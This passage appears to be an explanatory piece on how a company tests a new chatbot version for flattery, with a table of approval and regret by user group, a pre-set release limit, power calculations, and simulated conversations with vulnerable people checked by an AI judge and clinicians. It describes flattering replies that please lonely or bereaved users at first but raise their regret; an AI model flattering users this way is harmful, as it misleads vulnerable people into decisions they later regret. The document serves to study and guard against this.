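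Four weeks later, participants rate the advice again and report any decisions they regret. The researchers also test whether participants' beliefs about what they discussed have become more accurate. Participants then try to pick out the flattering replies from a mixed set. This test comes last because it would alert them to flattery. Each group is large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the fall in social satisfaction in the three-week experiment.

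The table shows the change from the current version to the new one, in percentage points. The last row is the average weighted by the groups' assumed shares of all users (40%, 30%, 25% and 5%).

| Group | Approval straight away | Approval four weeks later | People who regret a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular users, high quiz scores | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Regular users, low quiz scores | +3 | +2 | +1 |
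| New to chatbots | +5 | +2 | +2 |
| Lonely, bereaved or recovering | +9 | −12 | +10 |
| All users, weighted | +3.4 | +1.3 | +1.3 |

On average, people prefer the new version even after four weeks. The vulnerable group liked it most at first but least later. Before the test, the company promised not to release the version if regret rose by more than 5 points in any group, so it holds the version back.

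That limit is strict enough to be useful without blocking many harmless versions. If 10% of people regretted a decision with either version, chance would push at least one of the four groups over the limit in about 4% of evaluations. If regret in one group really doubled from 10% to 20%, the test would detect it about 98% of the time. The company also publishes how many people in each group answered the final survey, because the people harmed most may be the least likely to reply.

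The company uses simulations, based on anonymised records of real people, to represent those whom it would be wrong to expose. Using the same app as customers, it runs 500 long conversations with each version for each of three groups: people with psychosis, people in a suicidal crisis and teenagers. It also replays conversations donated by people whom chatbots have harmed.

An AI judge reads every conversation. Three clinicians answer specific questions about each conversation it flags and 300 that it doesn't, which shows how much the AI judge misses. The company publishes the rate of severe failures for each group, with each clinician's verdicts. If the clinicians reviewed all 500 of a group's conversations and found no severe failures, the true rate in simulated conversations of that kind could still be as high as 0.6%.
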